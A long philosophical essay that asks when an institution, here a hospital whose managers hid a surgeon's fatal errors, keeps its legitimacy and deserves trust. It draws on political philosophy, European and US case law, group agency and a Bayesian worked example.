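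On its own, this wording is too lenient. An institution that committed one massacre and never repeated it would not have persisted in wrongdoing, but few people would call it legitimate just afterward. Adams's phrase "sufficiently egregious" covers that case. But Adams says little about how an institution's response to a wrong affects its standing, which Buchanan and Keohane's wording takes into account. A regulator has reason to ask both how bad the wrong was and whether it is still going on.

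The second criterion is comparative benefit. An institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly more good and could be adopted without too much expense or disruption. The regulator has to compare the hospital with what would actually replace it. For some years there might be no replacement, and patients would have to travel further by ambulance to another hospital.

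The third is institutional integrity, which an institution lacks when there is a pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and its own stated procedures or major goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the Oil-for-Food Program, which the UN set up in the 1990s while Iraq was under sanctions. It let Iraq sell oil under strict controls and spend the money on food and other humanitarian goods, so that sanctions would put pressure on Saddam Hussein without starving his people. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam and his associates, and at least one senior UN official profited.

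The companies and the Iraqi government were responsible for much of this corruption. Buchanan and Keohane consider the most damning charge against the UN itself to be that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office had followed the UN's own accountability procedures. They conclude that these findings, together with earlier failures to account for resources, raised questions about the legitimacy of the Security Council and the secretariat, but not that either had lost it. The programme was one episode, but it involved thousands of transactions over several years and a failure by the people whose job was to check them.

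Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the three criteria it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them. They allow that an institution without integrity might still be legitimate if it gave important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives were worse. But they would not accept success at liberalising trade as an excuse for abusing human rights.

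Adams, by contrast, holds that an institution is either legitimate or not. But he also suggests that we can measure how much more wrong an institution could do before losing its legitimacy, which makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. The regulator needs both ideas, because an order to close a hospital is all or nothing, but a hospital near to losing its legitimacy needs more monitoring than one far from it.

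### Openness to outside criticism

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an institution meets these criteria, since insiders usually know much more about it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look at how the institution responds to requests for information. They think a persistent refusal to give outsiders the information they need to judge it is enough to create a presumption that it is illegitimate. They compare such an institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it. The buyer has good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the car, even without knowing what.

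On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a global institution that stays silent about its own performance loses the benefit of the doubt, unlike a criminal defendant, who in many legal systems can stay silent and keep the presumption of innocence. The burden of proof then falls on the institution. It seems right to treat the hospital similarly. If the regulator asks for the files on every death in the past ten years and the board keeps refusing, the board should have to show why the hospital deserves to stay open.

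They require more than published figures. Someone independent must check the information and make it usable, and outsiders must be able to challenge the terms on which the institution is held accountable. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, which does little for the people its policies affect. Similarly, the hospital's managers might have reported conscientiously every month to a board that asked only about costs.

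Buchanan and Keohane also think that scattered knowledge can keep officials honest. A theatre nurse, a coroner and a family's solicitor may each know something different, and none of them enough to expose the managers, but the managers cannot tell when the three might compare notes. Buchanan and Keohane admit that openness has drawbacks, such as negotiators taking aggressive positions for show when they bargain in public. They still favour a very strong presumption of openness, because the public can discuss and correct only what it can see.

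In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objects that Buchanan and Keohane treat political conflicts as gaps in knowledge. People disagree about what justice requires, and more information may not bring them closer to agreement. He also asks who is supposed to receive the comparative benefit. An international body that prevented irregular migration might suit governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants, and people cannot decide whose interests should count by calculating efficiency. He also argues that accountability requires punishment, not just giving reasons.

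The last objection is partly unfair, since Buchanan and Keohane list the power to impose sanctions as one of the three elements of accountability and think national legislatures are the right bodies to use it. They also name moral disagreement as a problem alongside uncertainty, and they want open institutions partly so that people can argue about goals. But Karlsson Schaffer is right that someone eventually has to settle those arguments, as a regulator does for a hospital. He is also right to ask who benefits. Closing a small emergency department and enlarging one in the city might save more lives overall but lead to more deaths in the town, and the criterion of comparative benefit provides no way to weigh those deaths against the lives saved.

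He suggests reading the criteria as a list of values that sometimes conflict, so people must use judgement to balance them. Buchanan and Keohane could accept this with little change to their view, because they already allow exceptions and differences of degree.

### Rawls on tolerable injustice

John Rawls takes a related view of laws in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thinks that citizens of a nearly just society, one with a broadly just constitution where serious injustices still occur, have a duty to support its institutions. This duty normally includes obeying some unjust laws, because no constitution can guarantee that a legislature will always get things right, and people who accept majority rule must expect to lose sometimes, even when they are right.

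Rawls limits how much injustice citizens must accept. Over time, its burden should fall more or less evenly on different groups, and it should not be too heavy in any particular case. Nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties, and a minority that has suffered injustice for many years may have no duty to comply at all. When an injustice is clear and substantial and ordinary appeals have failed, citizens may turn to civil disobedience, by which Rawls means breaking the law publicly and without violence to change it. People who do this reject a law or policy but still accept the constitution as a whole.

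Rawls's concern with how injustice is spread also applies to institutions other than legislatures. Suppose all three patients who died in the hospital came from the same poor estate, and the managers thought that families there were less likely to ask questions. People on the estate would have a much stronger complaint than if the victims had come from all over town, but a regulator who only counted incidents would miss the difference.

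His reason for tolerating injustice is harder to apply to the hospital. An unjust law can result from a fair vote in which everyone acted in good faith, but the managers' lie did not come from any fair procedure. The families therefore have no duty to put up with it as a condition of having a hospital. If they tolerate the hospital, it must be because of the other things it does.

### Does a state deserve the same presumption?

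The political philosopher A. John Simmons denies that states start with any presumption in their favour. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), he distinguishes whether there are good reasons to have a state instead of anarchy from whether a particular state has a right to direct and coerce particular people and to have them obey. He thinks a state gets this right only through its dealings with those people, above all their consent, and that most people have never consented. A good record does not give a state this right, just as a gardener's excellent work for everyone else in the street does not entitle him to mow your lawn without asking and then make you pay.

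Adams accepts much of this, including that most states have no general right to obedience. But he argues that a legitimate state needs only a right to function without coercive interference, which it has if it does not violate rights too badly. Many small facts can reduce the number of people a state wrongs, even if together they don't give everyone a duty to obey. Public officials have often promised to obey the law, so enforcing it against them generally does not wrong them. Other people may do better by following some of the state's directions than by relying on their own judgement. Adams also complains that, on the demanding standards now common among philosophers, only a few Scandinavian states might be legitimate, and that lawyers and political scientists tend to dismiss such theories as unrealistic.

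That complaint does not show that the demanding standards are wrong. Adams's argument also supports states less strongly than it supports hospitals. He bases the presumption on people's freedom to associate, but nobody asked most citizens whether they wanted to join. He accepts that coercion is at first sight a violation of rights, and that an institution which forces people to follow its rules can be legitimate only if a morally required goal makes it necessary. So a state must show that it meets this condition before it is presumed legitimate, while a golf club is presumed legitimate from the start. Crummey's account supports a similar conclusion, because if presumptions protect people who are vulnerable to coercion, citizens have a better claim to them than the state that coerces them.

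Simmons's objection therefore has more force against Whately's presumption than against Adams's. Whately favoured institutions because they exist, whereas Adams favours them to the extent that people have freely taken part in them. A hospital whose patients and staff are there willingly can qualify for Adams's presumption whether or not the state does.

### Stopping a wrong without stopping the institution

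In *When All Else Fails* (2018), Jason Brennan argues against the idea that governments and their agents have a special immunity from resistance. He argues that if you may use force to stop a private person from doing something seriously unjust, you may use it under the same conditions to stop an official from doing the same thing. A bystander who sees a man kicking someone helpless on the ground may pull him off. Brennan thinks the bystander may do the same if the man is a police officer, even in a democratic country whose police force is otherwise legitimate, because the force's general right to operate does not include a right to kick helpless people.

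If everyone may resist whatever they judge to be unjust, legitimacy may protect very little, and the disorder that Adams wants to prevent could return. Many people are bad judges of injustice, especially in their own case. Brennan can answer that we already face this risk with private wrongdoers. We let people defend themselves and others, but require that they have good reason to think force is necessary and use no more than they need. These conditions are often harder to meet against officials, since a victim may be able to go to court the next day, but easier to meet when waiting would be fatal.

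Brennan's view is compatible with Adams's if the right to function protects an institution's continued existence but not every act of its staff. Suppose the theatre nurse had found the third patient already under anaesthetic and the surgeon scrubbing up. If she had no other way to stop the operation, she could have blocked the door. She would have used force against a surgeon doing his job under the hospital's rules, without denying the hospital's right to stay open.

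### A right to stay open is not a reason to rely

Suppose the regulator decides that the hospital is still legitimate because the surgeon has gone, the families know the truth and the inspectors have the files. Nobody may now force the hospital to close. Some of those facts may interest the man with the bad hip, such as the inspectors having the files, but the decision itself gives him no reason to have his operation there.

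The presumption of innocence in criminal courts is a parallel. It determines what the state may do to a defendant, but it doesn't predict how he will behave. Suppose a jury acquits a man of assaulting a child because the evidence falls just short of proof. The state may not punish him, but the acquittal doesn't give his neighbours a reason to hire him as a babysitter.

The right to function that Adams describes is similarly narrow, protecting an institution only from coercion. He notes that one firm can drive another out of business through fair competition without violating its rights. The hospital's patients may therefore all go elsewhere without wronging it, even if it then runs out of money and closes. People may sometimes have a duty to join or support an institution, but Adams says that this duty comes from something else, such as justice. The only heart surgeon for a hundred miles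 might owe it to her neighbours to work at the hospital because they need her rather than because the hospital is legitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane think that people subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to comply with its rules, whatever they think of a particular rule, or at least not to interfere when others comply. But this is not a reason to believe what the institution says. For example, a hospital visitor can leave the ward at eight because the rules require it and still doubt her father's discharge letter.

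The same evidence can count against both an institution's legitimacy and its trustworthiness. According to Buchanan and Keohane, when an institution fails the test of integrity, we have reason to think the people running it are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent. Passing the test does not give us similar grounds for trust, because the standards for legitimacy are minimal.

People who do not know whether to trust an institution may still need a presumption, but a separate one. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, suggests that someone without enough reason for either trust or distrust needs a presumption one way or the other. Which one is reasonable depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. If the regulator wrongly closes the hospital, the whole town loses its emergency department, whereas the man who wrongly cancels his operation has a longer drive and perhaps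 a few more months of pain. He can therefore reasonably presume that the hospital is untrustworthy, even though the regulator must presume it fit to stay open.

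## Which wrongs count against the institution itself

Adams holds that an institution can forfeit its protection through egregious violations of rights. Applying this view requires deciding whether a wrong was bad enough and whether the institution committed it. The hospital's lawyer says that the concealment was one episode and that the two managers behind it have left. This addresses how often the hospital did wrong and whose wrong it was, but not how grave the wrong was or how much the people who committed it were to blame.

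An institution can do badly on one of these questions and well on the others. A clerk who posts test results to the wrong address every week wrongs many patients slightly. A porter who murders a patient commits one of the gravest wrongs, but only once, and he may have acted entirely on his own. Bacteria in the water pipes might kill five patients without anyone being at fault. An inspector who counts all three as "serious incidents" will learn little about the hospital from the total.

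### How grave: Radbruch's formula

After the Second World War, German courts had to decide how to treat people who had done terrible things that the law apparently allowed. *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, by the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch (1946), describes the trial of Puttfarken, a justice department clerk. Puttfarken had reported a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war, and a court had sentenced Göttig to death. The postwar court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that Göttig's judges were murderers even though they had followed legal procedure.

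Radbruch thought that enacted law should normally prevail even when it is unjust and does the public no good. People need to know what the law is and that courts will apply it consistently, and he counted this certainty as part of justice. But he made two exceptions, which lawyers now call Radbruch's formula. A statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. And a statute is not law at all when its makers did not attempt to be just and deliberately betrayed equality, which he considered the core of justice. He admitted that nobody could say exactly when injustice becomes intolerable, but thought the deliberate betrayal of equality was much easier to recognise. His examples include Nazi statutes that treated some human beings as subhuman.

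The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1958 that it is clearer to call such statutes law, but law too evil to obey. He thought saying they were never law hides a hard choice between letting informers go free and punishing them under a law passed afterwards. German courts nevertheless used the formula again in the 1990s, when they tried former East German border guards who had shot people fleeing to the West and argued that East German law had allowed it.

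Under the formula, one statute can be void while the rest of the code stays in force. Suppose the hospital's chief executive had ordered the theatre staff to describe the deaths as complications. By similar reasoning, the order would have had no authority over the nurse, who could have ignored it while still following the hospital's hand-washing rules. Condemning a whole institution normally takes more than one void order. Radbruch does condemn large parts of Nazi law together, but only because he thinks contempt for truth and for equal treatment ran through the regime from the beginning.

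A single act may still be enough to count against the institution itself. Suppose the hospital's board votes to kill a healthy patient and give his heart to the son of a rich donor. Few people would wait for a second case, because the wrong is extreme, the board intended it, and nobody in the hospital had the authority to overrule the board. The regulator might keep the wards open under new people, but the hospital would have no right to continue under that board. If one surgeon had secretly killed the same patient for the same reason, the wrong would have been just as grave, but the police could have arrested the surgeon without anyone having to consider closing the hospital.

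Radbruch also thought that only a higher court or the legislature should declare statutes void, because people could not rely on the law if any judge could set it aside. Similarly, the nurse may refuse a wicked order on her own judgement, but she shouldn't be the one to decide whether the hospital closes.

### How often: the European courts

Most wrongs are much less serious than killing a patient for his heart, so people also have to ask how many lesser wrongs are too many. Philosophers seldom give a threshold, but several European courts have had to set one to decide when one legal system should stop trusting another to respect people's rights.

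Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1974 that it would keep checking European Community law against German fundamental rights as long as the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. The decision is known as Solange I, from the German for "as long as". In Solange II, in 1986, the court thought that the Community's own Court of Justice was protecting rights well enough that it could stop these checks. In that case, German authorities had refused a company a licence to import preserved mushrooms from Taiwan, under Community rules meant to protect the market. The Court of Justice had found no grounds to invalidate the rules.

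The test in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* is whether the Communities, and in particular the decisions of the Court of Justice, "generally guarantee" effective protection of fundamental rights. As long as they do, the German court will not review Community law against German fundamental rights. The protection must be essentially equivalent to what the German constitution treats as inalienable, above all its guarantee of the essence of fundamental rights.

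Much of the case depended on the word "generally." The company complained that the Court of Justice had not given it a proper hearing. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that even if this were true, it would not show how the Court of Justice treated people in general. For the same reason, the German judges never decided whether the mushroom rules had violated the company's other rights.

Solange II still stands, and in 2000, in a dispute about bananas, the German court added that anyone who wants it to resume its review must show that European protection has generally fallen below the required level. That is very hard for a single complainant to do, but the court has found other ways to help individuals. *So Long as We Are a Constitutional Democracy*, a 2025 article, distinguishes the Solange decisions from the court's separate checks on whether EU acts exceed the EU's powers or damage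 Germany's constitutional identity. In 2015, without first asking whether European protection had generally fallen below the required level, the court relied on constitutional identity to stop the extradition to Italy of a man convicted there in his absence.

The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem. It enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which every EU member state has joined but the EU itself has not. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline, Bosphorus, had leased from the Yugoslav national airline, because European Community sanctions against Yugoslavia required it. Bosphorus had done nothing wrong, but it lost about three years of a four-year lease.

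In its Bosphorus judgment of 2005, the Strasbourg court held that a state may act on its obligations to an international organisation as long as the organisation protects fundamental rights in a way at least equivalent to the Convention. By "equivalent" the court meant comparable, not identical, and it considered both the rights the organisation guarantees and how it enforces them. When protection is equivalent, the court presumes that a state has complied with the Convention if it did no more than its membership required. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection of Convention rights was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case, but the airline that brought the Bosphorus case failed to show this.

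Unlike the mushroom importer, someone in the airline's position can win without proving that the whole system has failed. Six judges who agreed with the result still thought the court was asking too little of the Community. They warned that people might get weaker protection merely because their government had handed some of its powers to an international organisation.

The European Court of Human Rights has since made the presumption harder to rely on. It applies only if national authorities had no discretion and, in general, had made full use of the EU's own procedures for checking respect for rights. The court's *Leading judgments on EU Law* lists *Avotiņš*, a 2016 Latvian case in which it barred national judges from recognising other states' decisions automatically and mechanically. In *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* in 2021, the court found for the first time that carrying out a European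 arrest warrant had violated the ban on inhuman treatment, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2021). French judges had sent Moldovan to Romania despite solid evidence about the prison where he would be held, in which earlier inmates had had less than three square metres each. He rebutted the presumption only in his own case, so it still applies in others.

Scholars disagree about whether the presumption should survive. Pergantis, in *Recalibrating the 'Strict Obligations' Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection*, finds the later judgments consistent with the logic of Bosphorus but unfair to the people who bring cases. Imamović (2024), in *Post-EU Accession to the ECHR*, argues that the court should abandon the presumption once the EU joins the Convention. Accession may take a while. According to *Between lights and shadows*, the European Commission was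 still asking the Court of Justice in November 2025 whether a draft accession agreement was compatible with the EU's treaties.

EU states also have to trust one another. Under the EU's Dublin rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, and the others may send the claimant there. The rules are based on the presumption that every member state respects asylum seekers' rights. By 2011 that was plainly untrue of Greece, where detention and living conditions for asylum seekers were so bad that the European Court of Human Rights found they violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

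Later that year the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *N.S. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) that the presumption must be open to rebuttal. A state may not transfer an asylum seeker when it "cannot be unaware" of systemic deficiencies in the other state's asylum procedure and reception conditions that give substantial grounds for believing the person would face a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. Smaller failings are not enough, because the Court of Justice reasoned that if they were, states' obligations under the common asylum system would lose their substance.

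Governments soon argued that an asylum seeker always had to prove a systemic deficiency. On that reading, a woman who could show that she would face degrading conditions would still have to go if the system worked for most people. Lord Kerr (2014) rejected this argument in a UK Supreme Court case about returns to Italy. The Strasbourg court took the same view that year, holding that a person is owed the same protection whatever the source of the risk. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that a transfer could be unlawful without systemic flaws, for instance if the journey would badly harm someone who was seriously ill.

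The Dublin rules kept the systemic test. In December 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that they set two conditions for blocking an asylum seeker's transfer, systemic flaws and a resulting risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. The flaws must persist and must affect the asylum procedure and reception conditions generally. Italy had stopped taking asylum seekers back, but the judges held that this alone did not prove systemic flaws (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice interprets EU rules allowing systemic flaws to be found*). According to EU Law Analysis (2024), the asylum law of 2024 drops the reference to systemic flaws and keeps only the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment.

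None of these courts set a specific number of violations. They kept a high threshold for giving up on a whole system, but gradually stopped requiring individuals to meet it before they could escape a known danger. That seems right for the hospital too. A family doctor who refers patients there is a little like a state transferring asylum seekers, and she cannot investigate every surgeon before she writes a letter. But if the theatre nurse shows her the notes on the two deaths, she must not send anyone to that surgeon, however good the other departments are, though she can still send stroke patients to the hospital.

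The judges were also willing to tolerate occasional violations because they thought someone could correct them. The German court required independent courts that could examine the facts and impose sanctions, and the Strasbourg court checked whether the means of control had broken down. The hospital's medical director was supposed to provide that kind of control. Instead, he and the chief executive used their positions to stop the hospital from finding and removing a dangerous surgeon, so the lawyer understates what they did by calling it "one episode". The comparison has limits, since European judges also defer to one another to keep states cooperating, and that reason for leniency doesn't apply to a hospital.

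### Whose act: group agents and bad apples

The lawyer's other defence is that two individuals were at fault, not the hospital. Hawley would have some sympathy with this, since she thinks we should direct our resentment at individuals. But in *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as something that has goals and a picture of the world, and can act on that picture to pursue those goals. A group can do this if its members have procedures for forming joint judgements and acting on them.

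List and Pettit use a voting puzzle to show that we cannot always restate claims about a group as claims about its members. Suppose a panel of three doctors must suspend a surgeon if he both made a serious error and is likely to make another, and must not suspend him otherwise.

| | Serious error? | Likely to make another? | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dr Bell | Yes | No | No |
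| Dr Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three doctors on the panel think the surgeon made a serious error, and two think he is likely to make another, but only one thinks the panel should suspend him. If the panel adopts the majority view on all three questions, it contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and accepting what follows, but then it suspends a surgeon whom most of its members would have kept. To work out the panel's decision, someone would need to know its voting procedure as well as whether each doctor would suspend him.

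List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and controls which option it takes. A hospital that collects reports on deaths and can suspend surgeons seems to qualify. The control condition is the hardest to accept, because people do everything that a hospital does. List and Pettit compare this to a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule happens to hit the weak spot in the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, if a hospital punishes everyone who reports an error, someone will probably hide one, whoever works there. The person who hides it is still to blame, and so is the hospital. Hawley could accept that groups make decisions this way and still doubt that it makes sense to resent them.

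The US Supreme Court set a practical test for when a wrong counts against a city itself in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978). Women who worked for New York City had challenged a policy that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed to. The Court held that people can sue a city under the main federal civil rights statute when its policy or custom causes the violation of their rights, but not merely because it employs the person who violated them. A custom can count even if no one formally approved it, provided the practice is settled enough to work like a rule.

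The court later decided that a single decision can be a policy if the official who makes it has the final say on the matter. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), a county prosecutor with that authority told officers to go into a doctor's clinic to find two witnesses, and they broke down the door with an axe. His instruction counted as the county's policy. Under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), poor training can count too, but only if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights.

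*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how much this approach can excuse. Prosecutors in New Orleans withheld a laboratory report that would have helped clear John Thompson of an attempted robbery. He spent eighteen years in prison, fourteen of them on death row for a murder that a second jury later acquitted him of. A jury awarded him $14 million against the district attorney's office, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four because he had not shown a pattern of similar violations. In the ten years before his robbery trial, Louisiana courts had thrown out four convictions because the same office withheld evidence. The majority discounted those cases because none of them involved scientific or physical evidence. A rule about who pays damages may need narrow categories, but someone deciding whether that office respected defendants' rights would have good reason to count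 all five cases.

On the *Monell* approach, the surgeon's first fatal error isn't the hospital's wrong if the hospital had trained and supervised him properly. The concealment looks different because the chief executive and the medical director used their authority over who operated to keep him on the rota, much as the prosecutor used his authority in *Pembaur*. The lawyer can reply that the hospital's rules required honesty and that the board knew nothing. That reply would work if the chief executive had been stealing from the hospital, since he would have been acting against it and for himself. But he and the medical director used the hospital's records and its letters to the families, partly to protect its reputation, so the wrong was the hospital's as well as theirs and remains so after their resignations.

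The bad apple defence can succeed. Suppose a junior doctor had altered the notes to protect the surgeon, and the medical director had noticed within a week, suspended them both and told the family. The hospital would have employed a wrongdoer, but his superiors would have rejected what he did as soon as they could have known about it.

An institution cannot blame a wrong on one bad employee when its managers had already been told of the problem. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers dismissed the idea, and one remarked that the company already paid someone to do the job. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every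 level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that any one senior person was guilty. Under a British law of 2007, a court can convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter if its activities cause a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and the way senior managers ran things was a substantial part of that breach.

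Suppose that after the first death at the hospital, an anaesthetist had written to the medical director that the surgeon's hands shook during long operations, and the director had filed the letter unread. The surgeon would still be responsible for operating, but the hospital would share responsibility for the second death because it let him continue after that warning, even if nobody had yet told a lie.

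An unheeded warning should count against the institution if it was specific enough to act on, reached someone with the power to act, and left that person time to do so. These conditions matter because a large hospital receives thousands of complaints a year, and after a disaster anyone can pick out the one that mattered. An anonymous note saying that surgery is a mess would not meet them. But if managers had taught their staff not to send warnings, the fact that none reached them should not excuse them.

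### How culpable: from accident to intent

Lawyers often grade blame by what a person was thinking. Someone who causes harm by *accident* took proper care and could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it. A *negligent* person should have noticed a serious risk but didn't. A *reckless* person noticed it and went ahead without a good enough reason. A person who *intends* harm is trying to cause it. An artery might burst during surgery even though the surgeon did everything right, because he forgot to look at the scan, or because he operated knowing that his hands were shaking.

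These labels apply to particular results, so the same people can deserve several at once. The managers intended to deceive the first two families. They did not intend the third patient to die, but they knew the risk and kept the surgeon on the rota, so they were reckless about that death. The lawyer may truthfully say that nobody at the hospital wanted to hurt a patient. That clears the managers of intending the third death, which would be the worst kind of blame, but not of recklessness, which is the next worst.

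An institution's culpability is harder to grade than a person's, because the relevant knowledge may be scattered among its staff. Suppose one hospital clerk sees that a surgeon's patients often return with bleeding, another sees that he has failed an eye test, and neither knows what the other has seen. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. The same reasoning would make the hospital reckless even though no one there had noticed the risk. It seems more accurate to call the hospital negligent for having no way to combine the two facts. If managers had kept the clerks apart so that nobody would have to act, the hospital would be reckless.

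### When a safety failure is a wrong

A safety failure can be anything from an accident to a crime, and the amount of harm does not determine which. If an anaesthetic machine that has passed every check stops delivering oxygen during an operation, the patient may suffer brain damage without anyone having wronged him. The hospital may still owe him care and money.

Now suppose the manufacturer had warned the hospital a month earlier that a valve in this model sometimes sticks, and the hospital had kept using the model because replacements were expensive. The hospital would then have knowingly exposed the patient to the risk without a good enough reason. Knowingly exposing a patient to risk is not always wrong. Surgeons know that some patients will react badly to anaesthetics, but they are usually justified in operating because the operation is worth the risk, they have taken reasonable precautions,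 and the patient has agreed. If the hospital didn't tell the patient about the valve, the patient had no chance to agree to that risk.

The hospital could also wrong its patients by skipping a precaution it had promised. For example, it might tell them that a technician checks every machine each morning, then cut the checks to once a week to save money. Patients agreed to their operations partly because of the daily checks, so the hospital has wronged them even if no machine ever fails. If one does fail, the hospital is to blame for breaking its promise but not necessarily for the brain damage, because the valve might have stuck an hour after a perfect inspection. Saving money doesn't excuse the hospital, though a doctor would have a good excuse for skipping the check once to treat someone who was bleeding to death.

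Misleading people is a wrong in its own right. If a patient asks about the machines and the hospital says it knows of no problems while the manufacturer's letter sits in a drawer, it takes away his chance to go elsewhere. It has wronged him even if he wakes up perfectly well. (If managers hide the cause after a failure, they commit a further wrong, but this cannot turn an earlier accident into one.)

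A hospital that doesn't know of a risk, makes no promises and tells no lies may still be at fault if it is unaware only because it never looked. If every competent hospital tests its oxygen supply and this one does not, it has been negligent, and its ignorance is part of what it did wrong. How much testing it owed its patients depends on how bad the harm could be and what other hospitals could have found out at the time. Because the danger looks obvious to everyone once a valve has stuck, an investigator will learn most from documents written before the operation, such as the manufacturer's letter, the technician's log and the leaflet the hospital gave the patient.

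## What one serious wrong is evidence of

The man with the bad hip now knows what the managers did, but he still has to judge what sort of hospital it is and how it will probably behave next year. The daughter thinks the lie answers both questions. The lawyer says one episode cannot show whether a hospital is untrustworthy or unlucky. With a few assumptions about how often good and bad hospitals hide things, the man can work out whether the daughter or the lawyer is closer to the truth.

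### Updating on the concealment

Suppose there are two kinds of hospital. Managers conceal a serious wrong in 1 per cent of years at a careful hospital and in 10 per cent of years at a careless one. One hospital in ten is careless, and outsiders cannot tell which. Suppose too, for now, that outsiders learn of every concealment within the year. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

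A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an event is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A concealed wrong is ten times as probable at a careless hospital as at a careful one, so its likelihood ratio is 10. A clean year has a probability of 90 per cent at a careless hospital and 99 per cent at a careful one, so its ratio is 0.9/0.99, or 1/1.1. The man starts with the odds that the hospital is careless, which are 1 to 9, and multiplies them by the ratio for each thing he learns. (This is Bayes' theorem, written with odds.) After ten clean years and one concealment, the odds are

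1/9 × (1/1.1)^10 × 10 ≈ 0.43

which is a probability of 0.43/1.43, or 30 per cent. To forecast the coming year, he averages the rates for the two kinds of hospital, giving each rate as much weight as the chance that the hospital is of that kind.

| What the man knows | Chance that the hospital is careless | Chance of a concealed wrong in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1.9% |
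| Ten clean years | 4% | 1.4% |
| Ten clean years, then one wrong | 30% | 3.7% |
| The same, then a second wrong the next year | 81% | 8.3% |

On these figures the daughter and the lawyer are both mistaken. The concealment makes the hospital about seven times as likely to be careless, but it is still probably careful. The risk for the coming year nearly triples but remains under 4 per cent. Whether that risk justifies cancelling the man's operation depends on what he stands to lose by cancelling and by going ahead.

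The chair of the charity is right that the ten good years count, though they count for less than she thinks. Without them, the same concealment would have raised the chance of carelessness from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. But even careless hospitals have clean years nine times out of ten, so a clean year is weak evidence. Each one divides the odds of carelessness by only 1.1, and one concealment cancels about 24 of them.

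If managers at careful hospitals instead concealed a serious wrong in 5 per cent of years, the likelihood ratio of a concealment would fall from 10 to 2. After ten clean years, the chance that the hospital is careless would be 6 per cent, and the concealment would raise it to only about 11.5 per cent. The forecast chance of a concealment in the coming year would barely rise, from 5.3 to 5.6 per cent. The man would have reason to think worse of hospitals in general, but little reason to think that this one is worse than the hospital in the next town.

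The argument between the daughter and the lawyer therefore depends mostly on the likelihood ratio. When he says that any organisation with thousands of staff will eventually have such an episode, he is claiming that careful hospitals have such episodes nearly as often as careless ones. He could support this with the results of inquiries at other hospitals. If those inquiries seldom find managers hiding deaths, he is wrong, however large his client is.

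The seriousness of a wrong doesn't determine how strong it is as evidence about the institution. A porter's murder of a patient is worse than most cover-ups. But if he had no criminal record and gave no warning signs, a careful hospital would have hired him almost as readily as a careless one, so the murder is little evidence of carelessness (its likelihood ratio is near 1). Suppose instead that an inspector finds that someone has already filled in the drug fridge's temperature log for the next three days. Nobody has come to harm, but the log is strong evidence of carelessness because careful hospitals almost never have logs like that.

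### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that a hospital is permanently careful or careless, although hospitals change. If whether a hospital is careful depends mainly on who runs it, and the chief executive and medical director arrived only three years ago, then only the last three clean years are evidence about them. The chance that the hospital was careless under them is then 45 per cent, not 30. Their resignation also makes the concealment weaker evidence of how the hospital will behave in future, unless the board that chose them would choose similar people again.

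The calculation also treats each year as a separate trial. The managers falsified the records of two deaths, but the second false record followed from the same agreement to keep the cause quiet. Counting the records as two concealments would multiply the odds by ten twice and give 81 per cent. Wrongs at different hospitals can also share a cause. If the government began to fine the hospitals with the highest death rates, managers at several of them might start hiding deaths in the same year, including at hospitals that had been careful until then. And if inspectors find a second concealment soon after the first, it may be because they are looking harder.

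The least realistic assumption is that every concealment comes to light. If only one in five does, at both kinds of hospital, a clean record becomes weaker evidence of care, but a discovered concealment is still as strong a sign of carelessness as before. A year with no known concealment then has a probability of 98 per cent at a careless hospital and 99.8 per cent at a careful one, so ten such years lower the chance of carelessness only from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent. A concealment that then comes to light raises it to 48 per cent, because its likelihood ratio is still 10.

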